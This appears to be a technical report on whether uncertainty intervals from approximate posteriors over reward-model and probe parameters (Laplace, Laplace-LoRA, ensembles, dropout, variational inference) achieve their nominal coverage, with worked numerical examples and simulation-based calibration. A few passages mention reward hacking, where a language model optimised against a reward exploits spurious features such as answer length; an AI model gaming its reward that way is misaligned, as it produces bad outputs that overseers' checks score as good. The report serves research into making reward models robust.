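# Calibration of uncertainty from approximate posteriors over reward-model parameters

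## What calibrated uncertainty means for a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained to give higher numerical scores to the responses people prefer. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard procedure for tuning large language models. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, then adjust the language model towards responses that score well. The comparisons are noisy and limited in number, so many different settings of the reward model's parameters fit them about equally well.

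Bayesian statistics describes this situation with a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters given the data. A posterior yields intervals. For example, one response's reward might exceed another's by between 0.2 and 0.9 with 95% probability. The exact posterior is infeasible to compute for a model of realistic size, so practitioners use a simpler distribution, called an approximate posterior. This report is about whether intervals from such approximations contain the true values as often as they should. The same question arises for probes, which are small models that researchers train to detect a property from a neural network's internal activations.

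### Reward models and probes as logistic regression

The usual link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses y and y' to the same prompt,

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(y) − r(y') is called the reward contrast. A contrast of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that y is preferred to y', a contrast of 1 gives 0.73, and a contrast of 3 gives 0.95. Most of what follows is about intervals for this contrast.

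Developers commonly build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If that layer is linear, the reward is a weighted sum of the features that the network computes for the prompt and response (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). The reward contrast is then the same weighted sum applied to the difference between two feature vectors. With the rest of the network frozen, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Developers often train the whole network as well, which causes much of the computational difficulty.

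A linear probe is also logistic regression. Its inputs are activations, the internal numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, and the network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical probe, which takes the activation vector h at the last token of a sentence and models the probability of the positive label as σ(w·h + b). Training chooses w and b to minimise the average log loss plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of w. A probe can also have more than two classes, like the one in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which predicts which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into a language model.

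Minimising log loss plus a squared penalty on w finds the peak of a posterior whose prior (the distribution over parameters before any data) is normal and centred on zero. Fitting a regularised probe or reward head therefore gives the peak of this posterior but not its width.

### Intervals, and the two sources of uncertainty

A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of a quantity's posterior probability. A 95% interval, for example, might run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. Coverage is how often such intervals contain the true value, and the nominal rate is how often they should, here 95%. Intervals are overconfident if their coverage is below the nominal rate and conservative if it is above.

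Practitioners act on the widths of these intervals. Some subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward, so that the language model is rewarded less for responses with uncertain scores. Others send the comparisons with the widest intervals to annotators first. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) states that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks real uncertainty about the reward.

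Uncertainty about parameters is different from randomness in labels. If two responses are equally good, about half of the annotators will choose each, and knowing the rewards exactly would not change that split. Researchers call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty about the parameters epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, separates the two with a standard identity. The variance of a label equals the posterior variance of the preference probability (epistemic) plus the posterior average of the label's variance given the parameters (aleatoric).

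Suppose the predicted preference is 0.5, so the label's total variance is 0.25. If the posterior puts all its mass on a contrast of 0, all of that variance is label randomness, and more data will not reduce it. If the posterior is instead split evenly between contrasts of +2.2 and −2.2, which correspond to preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, then 0.16 of the variance is parameter uncertainty and 0.09 is label randomness. A few more labels on that pair would remove nearly all of the 0.16. A reward model that outputs only a score gives the same 0.5 in both cases.

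All this assumes that rewards are fixed numbers and only the annotator's choice is random. Some researchers also add normally distributed noise to each reward, which pulls the predicted preferences towards 0.5. *RewardUQ* uses the simpler and more common assumption of fixed rewards, so its intervals for reward contrasts reflect only parameter uncertainty.

### What the true value can be

Coverage presupposes a true value, which needs careful definition for a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they show that equivalent functions produce the same preference probabilities. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 2 from every response to another changes no comparison, because each comparison is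 between responses to the same prompt, so more annotation can't distinguish between equivalent functions. A class of reward functions can therefore reproduce the true preference probabilities exactly without containing the true reward function, a fact that *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses in its proofs.

So a single reward has no true value that comparison data could reveal, while a reward contrast does. Under the Bradley-Terry model the contrast is the log-odds of the preference. If 70% of an unlimited supply of labels would favour y, the true contrast is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In a simulation the matter is simpler still, since the true contrast is whatever the simulator used to generate the labels. (Real annotators may not follow the Bradley-Terry model at all, and then it is much less clear what an interval should contain.)

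The undetermined constant can make the difference between two rewards look too uncertain when people compute an interval for each reward separately. Suppose two responses share an uncertain offset with standard deviation 1, and each reward has a further independent uncertainty of 0.1. Each reward then has a standard deviation of about 1, and combining the top of one 95% interval with the bottom of the other gives a range of ±3.9 for the difference between the rewards. The correct range is ±0.28, because the offset cancels in the subtraction. *RewardUQ* describes a version of this problem in ensembles, which are groups of separately fitted reward models whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. The members can differ by constants that don't affect the training loss, which inflates their standard deviation. A penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero limits these differences.

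Priors have the same redundancy. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that different parametrisations of the scores may give the same distribution of log-odds. For instance, adding a shared random offset to rewards with independent normal priors does not change the distribution of their contrasts. Anyone comparing two priors should therefore look at the contrasts they imply.

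Individual weights are also poor targets. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can identify only the directions in weight space that change reward differences. If no training pair has responses that differ along some direction in feature space, the likelihood is flat in that direction, and under the usual independent normal prior the posterior there equals the prior. Individual weights mean even less in a network with hidden layers, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. A probe has no undetermined additive constant, because its labels determine the intercept b. But its activations tend to be strongly correlated, so many different weight vectors give nearly the same outputs. The sensible target is therefore the probe's output on a given input.

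### Three properties called calibration

Much confusion in this area comes from the term "well calibrated", which may mean any of three things when applied to a reward model.

**Predicted probabilities that match frequencies.** Among all pairs for which the model predicts a preference of 0.8, people should choose the favoured response 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

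ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

If a fifth of the predictions fall in a bin where they average 0.8, and people agree with them 70% of the time, that bin adds 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.02 to the expected calibration error (ECE). The order of responses in a pair is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, flipping the label when it swaps the responses. ECE requires only held-out labels, which largely explains its popularity. But the calculation doesn't use uncertainty intervals, so even a reward model without a posterior has an ECE.

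To measure **prior-averaged coverage**, one draws true parameters from the prior, generates data from the model with those parameters, computes the posterior, and checks whether the interval contains the truth. Over many repetitions, intervals from the exact posterior contain the truth at the nominal rate. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, explains why. Drawing parameters from the prior and then data given those parameters produces the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then parameters from the posterior given those data. Given the data, the true parameter is therefore distributed like a draw from the posterior, so it lands in a region holding 95% of the posterior with probability 95%.

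The argument holds for any sample size and any kind of model, but only if the posterior is exact, so it gives no guarantee for an approximation. A shortfall in this kind of simulation, beyond chance variation, means that something is wrong with the computation. Simulation-based calibration, the main check in the following sections, is based on this.

In **fixed-truth coverage**, the true parameter stays the same and only the data vary. This is closer to what a user of one reward model wants to know, since there is one population of annotators and one set of unknown true contrasts.

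Even an exact posterior can miss the nominal coverage rate when the true value is held fixed. Suppose a contrast has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we measure it once with normal error of standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is half the measurement, and the 95% interval extends 1.39 either side of it. If the true contrast is 0, these intervals cover it 99.4% of the time. Coverage falls to 96% at a true contrast of 1, 78% at 2 and 41% at 3, because the prior pulls every estimate towards zero. Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 95%. *Simulation-based population inference of LISA's Galactic binaries* (2025), from gravitational-wave astronomy, warns more generally that some regions of parameter space may over-cover while others under-cover, so coverage that is exact on average may not be exact in any particular region.

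More data reduce the problem in this example, and a hundred such measurements raise coverage at a true contrast of 2 to 94.7%. But it would be rash to expect the same for a reward head with thousands of weights, many of which the comparisons barely constrain. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, argue that good coverage averaged over the prior does not generally justify expecting good behaviour at a fixed true value, and they give an example from cosmology. They trained a neural network to approximate the posterior of one parameter of the early universe, then examined its posteriors on simulations where the true value was always zero. The approximation passed the standard coverage tests, but when they gave it two summary statistics together, the posteriors were often too wide, and sometimes wider than those from either statistic alone. Their model differs in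 kind from a reward model, and its error was on the cautious side, but people would run the same tests on a reward model.

### Passing one test and failing another

A reward model's predicted preferences can be close to the true frequencies even when its posterior has poor coverage. Suppose the true contrast between two responses is 0, so annotators split evenly, and the approximate posterior for the contrast is normal with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.01. The predicted preference is σ(0.1), or about 0.525, while the true preference is 0.5. Most people would accept this error of 0.025, and it would take around 1,600 labels on such pairs for the discrepancy to reach two standard errors. But the 95% posterior interval runs from 0.080 to 0.120, and the true contrast is ten posterior standard deviations from the mean.

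A coverage rate describes how often intervals contain the truth over repeated data sets, so one missed interval doesn't establish it. Suppose a fitting method's posterior means scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.1 over repeated data sets, but the method reports a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its 95% intervals contain the truth about 16% of the time, yet its predicted preference probabilities for evenly matched pairs are off by only 0.02 on average.

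ECE can be zero even when every interval misses the true contrast. For example, a bin could contain equal numbers of pairs with true preferences of 0.50 and 0.55, all given the posterior just described. The average prediction of 0.525 matches the overall frequency because the errors cancel, but the true contrasts, 0 and 0.20, are both far outside the interval. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence about the widths of the posterior.

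A method can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring the data and always returning the prior. With a standard normal prior on contrasts, each 95% interval then runs from −1.96 to 1.96 whatever the annotators chose, and these intervals cover 95% of true contrasts drawn from that prior. Both *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) and the practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) warn that the prior passes coverage checks. It also has an ECE of zero when each pair is counted in both orders, because every predicted preference is 0.5 and the observed frequency is 0.5 by construction.

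This method's intervals always cover a true contrast of 0 and never cover a true contrast of 3, so the failure shows up only when coverage is measured at a fixed true value. One safeguard is to run that test at several simulated true values. Another, which takes less computation, is to report interval widths alongside coverage and check that the widths shrink as comparisons accumulate.

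## How approximate posteriors are computed and where their widths go wrong

Practitioners compute approximate posteriors for reward models by fitting a Gaussian around the trained parameters, measuring how much several trained models disagree, injecting random noise at prediction time, or training a distribution directly. On the same preference data, these methods can give widths that differ several-fold. A linear reward head with one or two features is a good place to compare them, because its exact posterior is easy to check.

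### The Bayesian linear head

Take a frozen language model that turns each prompt and response into a feature vector z, and let the reward be θᵀz. For comparison i, write Δzᵢ = zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻ for the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The prior on θ is normal with mean zero and covariance λ⁻¹I. The number λ is the prior precision, or inverse variance, so λ = 4 gives each weight a prior standard deviation of 0.5. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

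−Σ log σ(θᵀΔzᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

This function has a single minimum, which is the posterior's peak, θ_MAP (for "maximum a posteriori"). The Laplace approximation replaces the function with a quadratic that has the same minimum and the same curvature there. The posterior then becomes a Gaussian with mean θ_MAP and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H = Σ wᵢ(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)ᵀ + λI, with wᵢ = σ′(θ_MAPᵀΔzᵢ) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

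and pᵢ is the fitted preference probability. Each comparison adds precision along its own feature difference. It adds most when the two responses are evenly matched (w = 0.25) and much less when one is clearly better (w = 0.045 at a contrast of 3). For a new pair with feature difference Δz, the contrast has mean θ_MAPᵀΔz and variance ΔzᵀH⁻¹Δz. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. A linear probe works the same way, with activations in place of feature differences.

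Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use this method on a linear head of about 512 parameters. Its exact Hessian has about 260,000 entries, whereas one for 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹. They add that a full network's Hessian may be indefinite, which means that the loss curves downwards in some direction and the inverse Hessian is not a valid covariance. The linear head avoids this because no comparison can add negative curvature and λI adds positive curvature in every direction.

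These intervals tend to be too narrow because the calculation treats the features as known. In a Gaussian approximation over all the weights, fixing some weights at their fitted values cannot increase the variance of a contrast, at least when the contrast is roughly linear in the weights, so an interval from the head alone is never wider than one from the full Gaussian with the same prior. The shortfall is probably worst for unusual responses. If the network gives such a response nearly the same features as an ordinary good one, Δz and the variance are both close to zero, however little the training data resemble that response.

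Many researchers still work only with the last layer because using every parameter takes too much computation. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how far a reward model's parameters must move before a response switches from above to below the average reward of its group. They wanted to perturb every parameter but perturbed only the head, because they found the gradient calculations infeasible for larger reward models. They also allow the same distance in every direction, so their result doesn't use the information in H about which directions the comparisons have constrained.

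An implementation can also make the intervals too wide. *RewardUQ* computes a standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z) for each response separately, then bounds the preference probability by adding the two half-widths. That sum is correct only if the errors in the two rewards have a correlation of −1. The correlation is often strongly positive, since both responses share a prompt and any undetermined offset. The *RewardUQ* package returns only the reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each response, which aren't enough to recover the correlation. Users who want an interval for the difference between two rewards need to compute its variance, ΔzᵀH⁻¹Δz, themselves.

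### Dropping the weights from the Hessian

Some implementations leave out the weights wᵢ. The practice goes back to *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a method for choosing which comparisons to send to annotators. Its theory uses the weighted Hessian, but its practical algorithm replaces this with the unweighted matrix V = Σ ΔzᵢΔzᵢᵀ + λI. The weights depend on θ and would need recomputing after every update, while V just gains a term for each new comparison. *RewardUQ* follows this approach for the same reason, but uses V to build intervals.

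A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is one feature, the prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the feature difference between two responses is 1, so that the contrast is θ itself. Annotators prefer the first response in 15 of 20 comparisons. Setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero gives

15 − 20σ(θ) − θ = 0,

so θ_MAP ≈ 0.88. (Without the prior, the estimate would be ln(15/5), or about 1.10.) The fitted preference is 0.71 and each weight is about 0.21. The Hessian is therefore 20 × 0.2075 + 1 ≈ 5.15, and the Laplace standard deviation is 1/√5.15 ≈ 0.44. Without the weights the Hessian is 20 + 1 = 21, and the standard deviation is 0.22.

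The 95% interval is 0.01 to 1.74 with the weights and 0.45 to 1.30 without them. If the weighted posterior is right, the narrower interval contains the true contrast with probability 67%. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.45, and puts 66% of the probability in the narrower interval. So the Laplace approximation works well here, and nearly all of the shortfall from 95% comes from omitting the weights.

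Leaving out w overstates the precision contributed by the data at least fourfold, because w never exceeds 1/4. Where the data dominate the prior, the standard deviation is at most about half what it should be. The error is larger when the training pairs are lopsided. If every training contrast had size 3, a nominal 95% interval would have only about 32% coverage. The weights make no difference in directions that no comparison has tested, because both matrices reduce to the prior there.

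This doesn't undermine the original use, because Das and colleagues only need to rank candidate pairs by uncertainty, and multiplying every variance by the same constant leaves the ranking unchanged. Their proof also accounts for the missing factor, since it bounds the weighted variance by κ times an unweighted one, where κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ and is at least 4. But calculating an interval requires that factor, which varies across feature space.

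Tuning a multiplier on the interval's width can hide the mistake. *RewardUQ* sets each bound at the reward plus or minus β standard deviations, with β = 2 for two of its methods and β = 0.5 for the linear head. In the example above, replacing 1.96 with 3.96 would restore 95% coverage for the unweighted interval, but lopsided pairs of contrast 3 would need a multiplier of about 9. A β tuned on a mixture of pairs could therefore give the right coverage on average while making the intervals too wide for some pairs and too narrow for others. Setting β = 0.5 in the example would narrow the interval to 0.88 ± 0.11, which has about 20% coverage. *RewardUQ*'s actual bounds are wider because it adds the half-widths, so this figure is a poor guide to their coverage.

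The equations printed in *RewardUQ* would also widen the intervals because they weight the penalty differently in the fit and in the Hessian. The fit minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², but the Hessian sums over comparisons and then adds λI. Minimising an average over n comparisons with penalty λ gives the same answer as minimising the sum with penalty nλ. With about 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, one of the values *RewardUQ* tried, the fit corresponds to a prior precision of 620, while the printed Hessian has 0.01. In a direction about which the comparisons provide no information, the posterior standard deviation would then be 10 instead of 0.04. The code may rescale λ somewhere, so it would be worth checking the source of the linear head before calling this an error.

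### Laplace-LoRA

One way to include uncertainty about the features is to apply the Laplace approximation to a small set of parameters spread throughout the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, provides such a set. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product BA, where B has few columns and A has the same number of rows. If that number, the rank, is 8, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix requires about 65,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

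*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which leaves fine-tuning unchanged and estimates the uncertainty afterwards. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) applied it to a reward model with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The method has three steps.

1. Fine-tune the LoRA weights as usual and take the result as θ_MAP.
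2. Estimate the curvature with the Fisher information matrix F, which is built from gradients and never has negative curvature. The covariance of the weights is Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹, as *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, gives it. (Both papers by Yang and colleagues print the prior term with the wrong sign.)
3. Replace the network with its linear approximation around θ_MAP, so that r(x, y) ≈ r_MAP(x, y) + Jᵀ(θ − θ_MAP), where J is the gradient of the reward with respect to the LoRA weights. The reward is then Gaussian with mean r_MAP(x, y) and variance JᵀΣJ.

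For comparison data this is closely related to the linear head. The exact Fisher matrix is Σ wᵢ ΔJᵢΔJᵢᵀ, with the same weights as before but with gradient differences in place of feature differences. The variance of a contrast is ΔJᵀΣΔJ. Yang and colleagues compute a variance for each response and, when choosing the best of many responses, subtract a multiple of the variance or of its square root from the reward.

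The exact F is still too large to use. Rank-8 LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has about 6 million weights, so F would have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate it layer by layer, treating A and B as separate layers. Within each layer they use a Kronecker product, which combines a small matrix for the layer's inputs with another for the gradients at its outputs. This approximation adds only 1–5% to memory use, but it ignores correlations between layers.

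Ignored correlations can make an interval too wide or too narrow, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose 20 comparisons, each with weight 0.2, all have the feature difference (1, 1), and the prior precision is 1. The Hessian has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it. Deleting the off-diagonal entries has these effects:

| Feature difference of the new pair | Correct standard deviation | Standard deviation without correlations | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
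|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 0.47 | 0.63 | 99% |
| (1, −1), never tested | 1.41 | 0.63 | 62% |

The intervals are conservative for pairs that resemble the training data and overconfident for pairs that separate features that were correlated in that data. A language model optimised against the reward may well produce pairs of the second kind. Laplace-LoRA keeps the correlations within each layer. These appear to matter, since a fully diagonal version that Yang and colleagues also tried gave no consistent improvement in expected calibration error (ECE).

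The prior precision λ also has a large effect on interval width. Each comparison adds precision in one direction of weight space, so 10,000 comparisons can inform at most 10,000 of 6 million directions. The exact calculation leaves the remaining directions at the prior variance, 1/λ. If a response's gradient lies mostly in these uninformed directions, λ essentially determines the width of its interval. Yang and colleagues choose λ after training, either by maximising an estimate of the probability of the training data or by tuning on held-out examples.

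Their experiments suggest how sensitive the results are to this choice. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. On the small version of Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of 31.2%. A Laplace approximation on the output layer's LoRA weights alone reduced this to 22.8%, and one on all the LoRA weights reduced it to 2.1%. The evidence against stopping at the last layer was weaker when they tuned λ on held-out data. The ECEs were then 11.6% for the last-layer method and 7.8% for the all-layer method, and on the medium version of the test the last-layer method did slightly better (3.8% against 4.8%).

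These figures concern predicted probabilities and don't measure coverage. Averaging over a wide posterior pulls predictions away from 0 and 1, which helps an overconfident model whether or not the width is right. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by a constant and uses no posterior, had an ECE of 4.6% on the ARC-Challenge science questions, compared with 7.5% for Laplace-LoRA on all layers.

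Laplace-LoRA also describes only one peak of the posterior. The posterior for a linear head has just one, but the posterior for a network with LoRA weights has many. Some of these peaks make the same predictions, since rotating B and A in opposite ways leaves their product unchanged, but others make different predictions. The curvature at the fitted peak gives no information about distant peaks. If half of the posterior probability belonged to a distant peak with a quite different contrast, a 95% interval around the fitted peak would contain the truth about 48% of the time.

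Overfitting has the opposite effect. If fine-tuning has pushed the training contrasts up to 6, each weight is about 0.0025, a hundredth of its value for an evenly matched pair. F is then very small, so the intervals are wide even with many comparisons.

### Ensembles

An ensemble estimates the reward as the mean of its members' rewards and the uncertainty as their standard deviation, without needing a Hessian. *RewardUQ* uses one ensemble of 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen language model and another of eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head. Ensembles can represent several peaks of the posterior, which a single Gaussian can't. However, how much the members disagree depends on what differs between them in training, so their standard deviation need not match the posterior's.

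In the example with 15 wins out of 20, ensemble members that differ only in their random starting points all converge to 0.88, because the loss has a single minimum. Their standard deviation is zero, while the exact posterior's is 0.45.

A realistic spread requires randomising both the prior and the data. Randomising the prior means drawing a random value from it for each member and penalising the member for moving away from that value instead of from zero. In the example, this alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.19, and a nominal 95% interval covers about 61%. If each member also trains on its own resampled set of 20 comparisons, the standard deviation rises to about 0.42, close to the correct figure, because the random prior values contribute a variance of roughly λ/H² and the resampling roughly Σwᵢ/H², which add up to 1/H. *RewardUQ* penalises each member's distance from its random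 starting point but trains all members on the same comparisons, so it has only part of this variation.

Members also tend to be too similar because they share a pretrained network. Yang and colleagues cite work by Zhai and colleagues, who criticised ordinary LoRA ensembles for being too homogeneous and added a penalty to make the members differ. Ono and colleagues describe a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that optimisation against an ensemble still exploits spurious features when all the members agree on them. If every member has learnt that longer answers are better, they will agree about a long, bad answer and the interval will be narrow. Adding more members estimates the same small spread more precisely and doesn't make it any wider. (A small ensemble has the further drawback that a true value can take only a few ranks among its members, which matters for the checks described later.)

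The undetermined constant has the opposite effect, because differences in the members' overall level inflate the spread of individual rewards. *RewardUQ* penalises uncentred rewards in proportion to (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))² for each training pair. This penalty depends only on the sum of the two rewards, so it restrains the level without directly shrinking the contrast between them. It is simpler to compute the contrast within each member and take the standard deviation of those contrasts, because the constant then cancels exactly. If an ensemble has too little real disagreement and too much variation in level, its intervals for single rewards could by chance be about the right width, but its intervals for contrasts would still be too narrow.

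### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal features to zero during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, running the model several times with different random masks and treating the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applies 20 masks just before the final layer of a language model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is then a multiple of the log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained and original models, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in contrasts between responses to the same prompt.

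For a linear head the spread has a simple formula. If dropout removes each feature with probability q, rescales the remaining features by 1/(1 − q), and uses the same mask for both responses, the variance of a contrast is

(q/(1 − q)) Σⱼ θⱼ²Δzⱼ².

The formula for the standard deviation under dropout does not include the number of comparisons. In the running example, the dropout rates that *RewardUQ* tried (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) give standard deviations of 0.09, 0.20 and 0.29. With 15,000 wins in 20,000 comparisons, the correct standard deviation would fall to about 0.016, but the one from dropout at a rate of 0.1 would rise from 0.29 to 0.37, because θ would no longer be pulled towards zero.

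The formula also fails where data are missing. If the training pairs never differ in some feature, the penalty on θ keeps that feature's weight at zero, and dropping the feature changes nothing. Its dropout variance is therefore zero, even though its posterior variance is as large as the prior allows. With a fixed rate, dropout can understate uncertainty about untested features and greatly overstate it about well-tested ones. A deep network with dropout in many layers is more complicated, but someone still has to choose the rate. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, dropout at a rate of 0.1 reduced the ECE on the small Winogrande set only from 31.2% to 29.4%.

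### Variational inference

Variational inference starts by choosing a convenient family of distributions, then searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual objective to maximise is

(average log-likelihood under q) − (Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the prior),

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are. Maximising this objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior. That divergence heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has little, and penalises it much less for missing places where the posterior has a lot. If the family is too simple, the resulting widths therefore tend to be too small.

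A common choice is to approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. In the two-weight example above, the best such fit gives each weight a variance of 1/5, the same variance as deleting the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Its nominal 95% intervals therefore have the same coverage, 99% for familiar pairs and 62% for pairs in the untested direction.

*BLoB* (2024) applies this approach to LoRA, learning the means and variances by backpropagation during fine-tuning, whereas Laplace-LoRA adds the uncertainty afterwards. BLoB places independent Gaussians on the entries of A and gives B no distribution. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the implied distribution over the full weight matrix is degenerate, because random changes to A can alter the layer's output only in directions that B can produce.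 With rank 8 and 4,096 outputs, the distribution allows variation in only 8 of the 4,096 directions. This is another form of the frozen-features problem, and it also makes intervals narrower than a posterior over all the weights would.

Another approach is to have the network output a distribution. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, propose a reward model that takes several example comparisons as input along with the pair it scores, so users can steer it towards particular preferences. For each response y, it produces a utility u and a confidence score s. It models the probability that y beats y′ with a Beta distribution, which is standard for quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean is μ = σ(u − u′), the usual Bradley-Terry formula, and its concentration is τ = softplus(s) + softplus(s′) + 1, where softplus(x) =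 log(1 + eˣ). A larger τ means a narrower distribution.

The training loss rewards high probability for the observed winner and adds a KL penalty with weight λ(N) = λ/N, where N is the number of example comparisons in the prompt. (This λ is a penalty weight and not a prior precision.) Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single observed preference and a Beta(α₀, β₀) prior, the loss is lowest at

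τ* = α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ(N).

They use the uniform prior, α₀ = β₀ = 1. With λ = 1 and one example, τ* = 3 and the optimal distribution is Beta(2, 1), which is the correct Bayesian posterior after one win. With 16 examples, τ* = 18 and the 95% interval for the preference probability runs from 0.80 to almost 1. Reducing λ to 0.1, another value they tried, raises τ* to 162 on the same 16 examples and narrows the interval to between 0.977 and almost 1.

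With 16 examples and λ = 1, the formula treats one observed win as if it were 16 wins for the same pair. But the examples come from other prompts, and Hong and colleagues describe them as evidence about a shared standard of judgement, not as repeated observations of the target pair. How much the examples reveal about a new pair depends on how similar they are to it, which λ/N does not account for.

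The width that minimizes the loss doesn't depend on the amount of training data either. Suppose the model sees many pairs that it cannot distinguish from one another, and the first response wins in a share p of them. The loss is then lowest at Beta(1 + p/λ(N), 1 + (1 − p)/λ(N)), whose concentration is 2 + 1/λ(N) however many such pairs there are. A trained network won't reach this optimum exactly, and its confidence scores can vary between responses. But the method puts no posterior on the weights, so nothing in it makes the interval narrow as comparisons accumulate or widen when a response is unlike those in training.

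## Simulation-based calibration step by step

An approximate posterior can be too wide or too narrow, and a single fit doesn't show which. In a simulation, we know the true contrast and can compare the posterior with it. The simplest test fixes one true value, simulates data from it, and checks whether the posterior recovers it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use a small example to show why this test does not prove whether the posterior is correct.

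### Why one simulated truth is not enough

A parameter μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement y is normal around μ with variance 1. The true value of μ is 0, and the simulation produces y = 2.1, which is unusual but possible. A correct program computes the exact posterior, which has mean 1.05. A second program has a bug and uses a variance of 10 for both the prior and the measurement. Its posterior has the same mean but is much wider, so the true value falls well inside it. A tester might therefore accept the faulty program and reject the correct one.

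Talts and colleagues exaggerate the difference by giving the posterior standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, which are the variances. The standard deviations are 0.71 and 2.24, so the true value lies about 1.5 standard deviations from the correct posterior's mean (the paper gives "more than two") and 0.47 from the faulty one's. The correct posterior's 95% interval, −0.34 to 2.44, contains the true value. But its 80% interval, 0.14 to 1.96, misses it, while the faulty posterior's 80% interval contains it easily, so the paper's argument still holds.

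Simulating many data sets from the same true value doesn't help much. In the earlier example of a contrast measured once, which uses the same model, a correct program would look too cautious at a true value of 0 and badly broken at 3. The tester needs to try many true values drawn from the prior. The faulty program fails this test because its 50% intervals contain about 97% of those values.

### Why the rank of the truth is uniform

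Simulation-based calibration (SBC) draws a true parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, fits the posterior, and finds the rank of the true value among draws from that posterior. For a truth θ̃ and data y, it relies on the same identity as prior-averaged coverage:

p(θ̃) p(y | θ̃) = p(y) p(θ̃ | y).

Given the data, the truth is therefore one more draw from the exact posterior.

For example, suppose a contrast is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and an annotator compares the two responses once. In 1,000 simulations, the true contrast is +1 in about 500, and the first response wins about 365 of those comparisons. It also wins about 135 of the comparisons in which the contrast is −1. The true contrast is therefore +1 in about 73% of the simulations that the first response wins, which matches the posterior probability that Bayes' rule gives after one win.

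Let θ₁, …, θ_L be independent draws from the exact posterior. Given y, the truth and these draws are L + 1 independent values from the same distribution, so they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If we compute one number from each, such as a reward contrast, and sort the L + 1 numbers, the truth is therefore equally likely to land in any position. Its rank, the number of draws below it, takes each of the values 0, 1, …, L with probability 1/(L + 1). This holds for every data set, so it also holds across data sets. Talts and colleagues prove the same theorem by integration.

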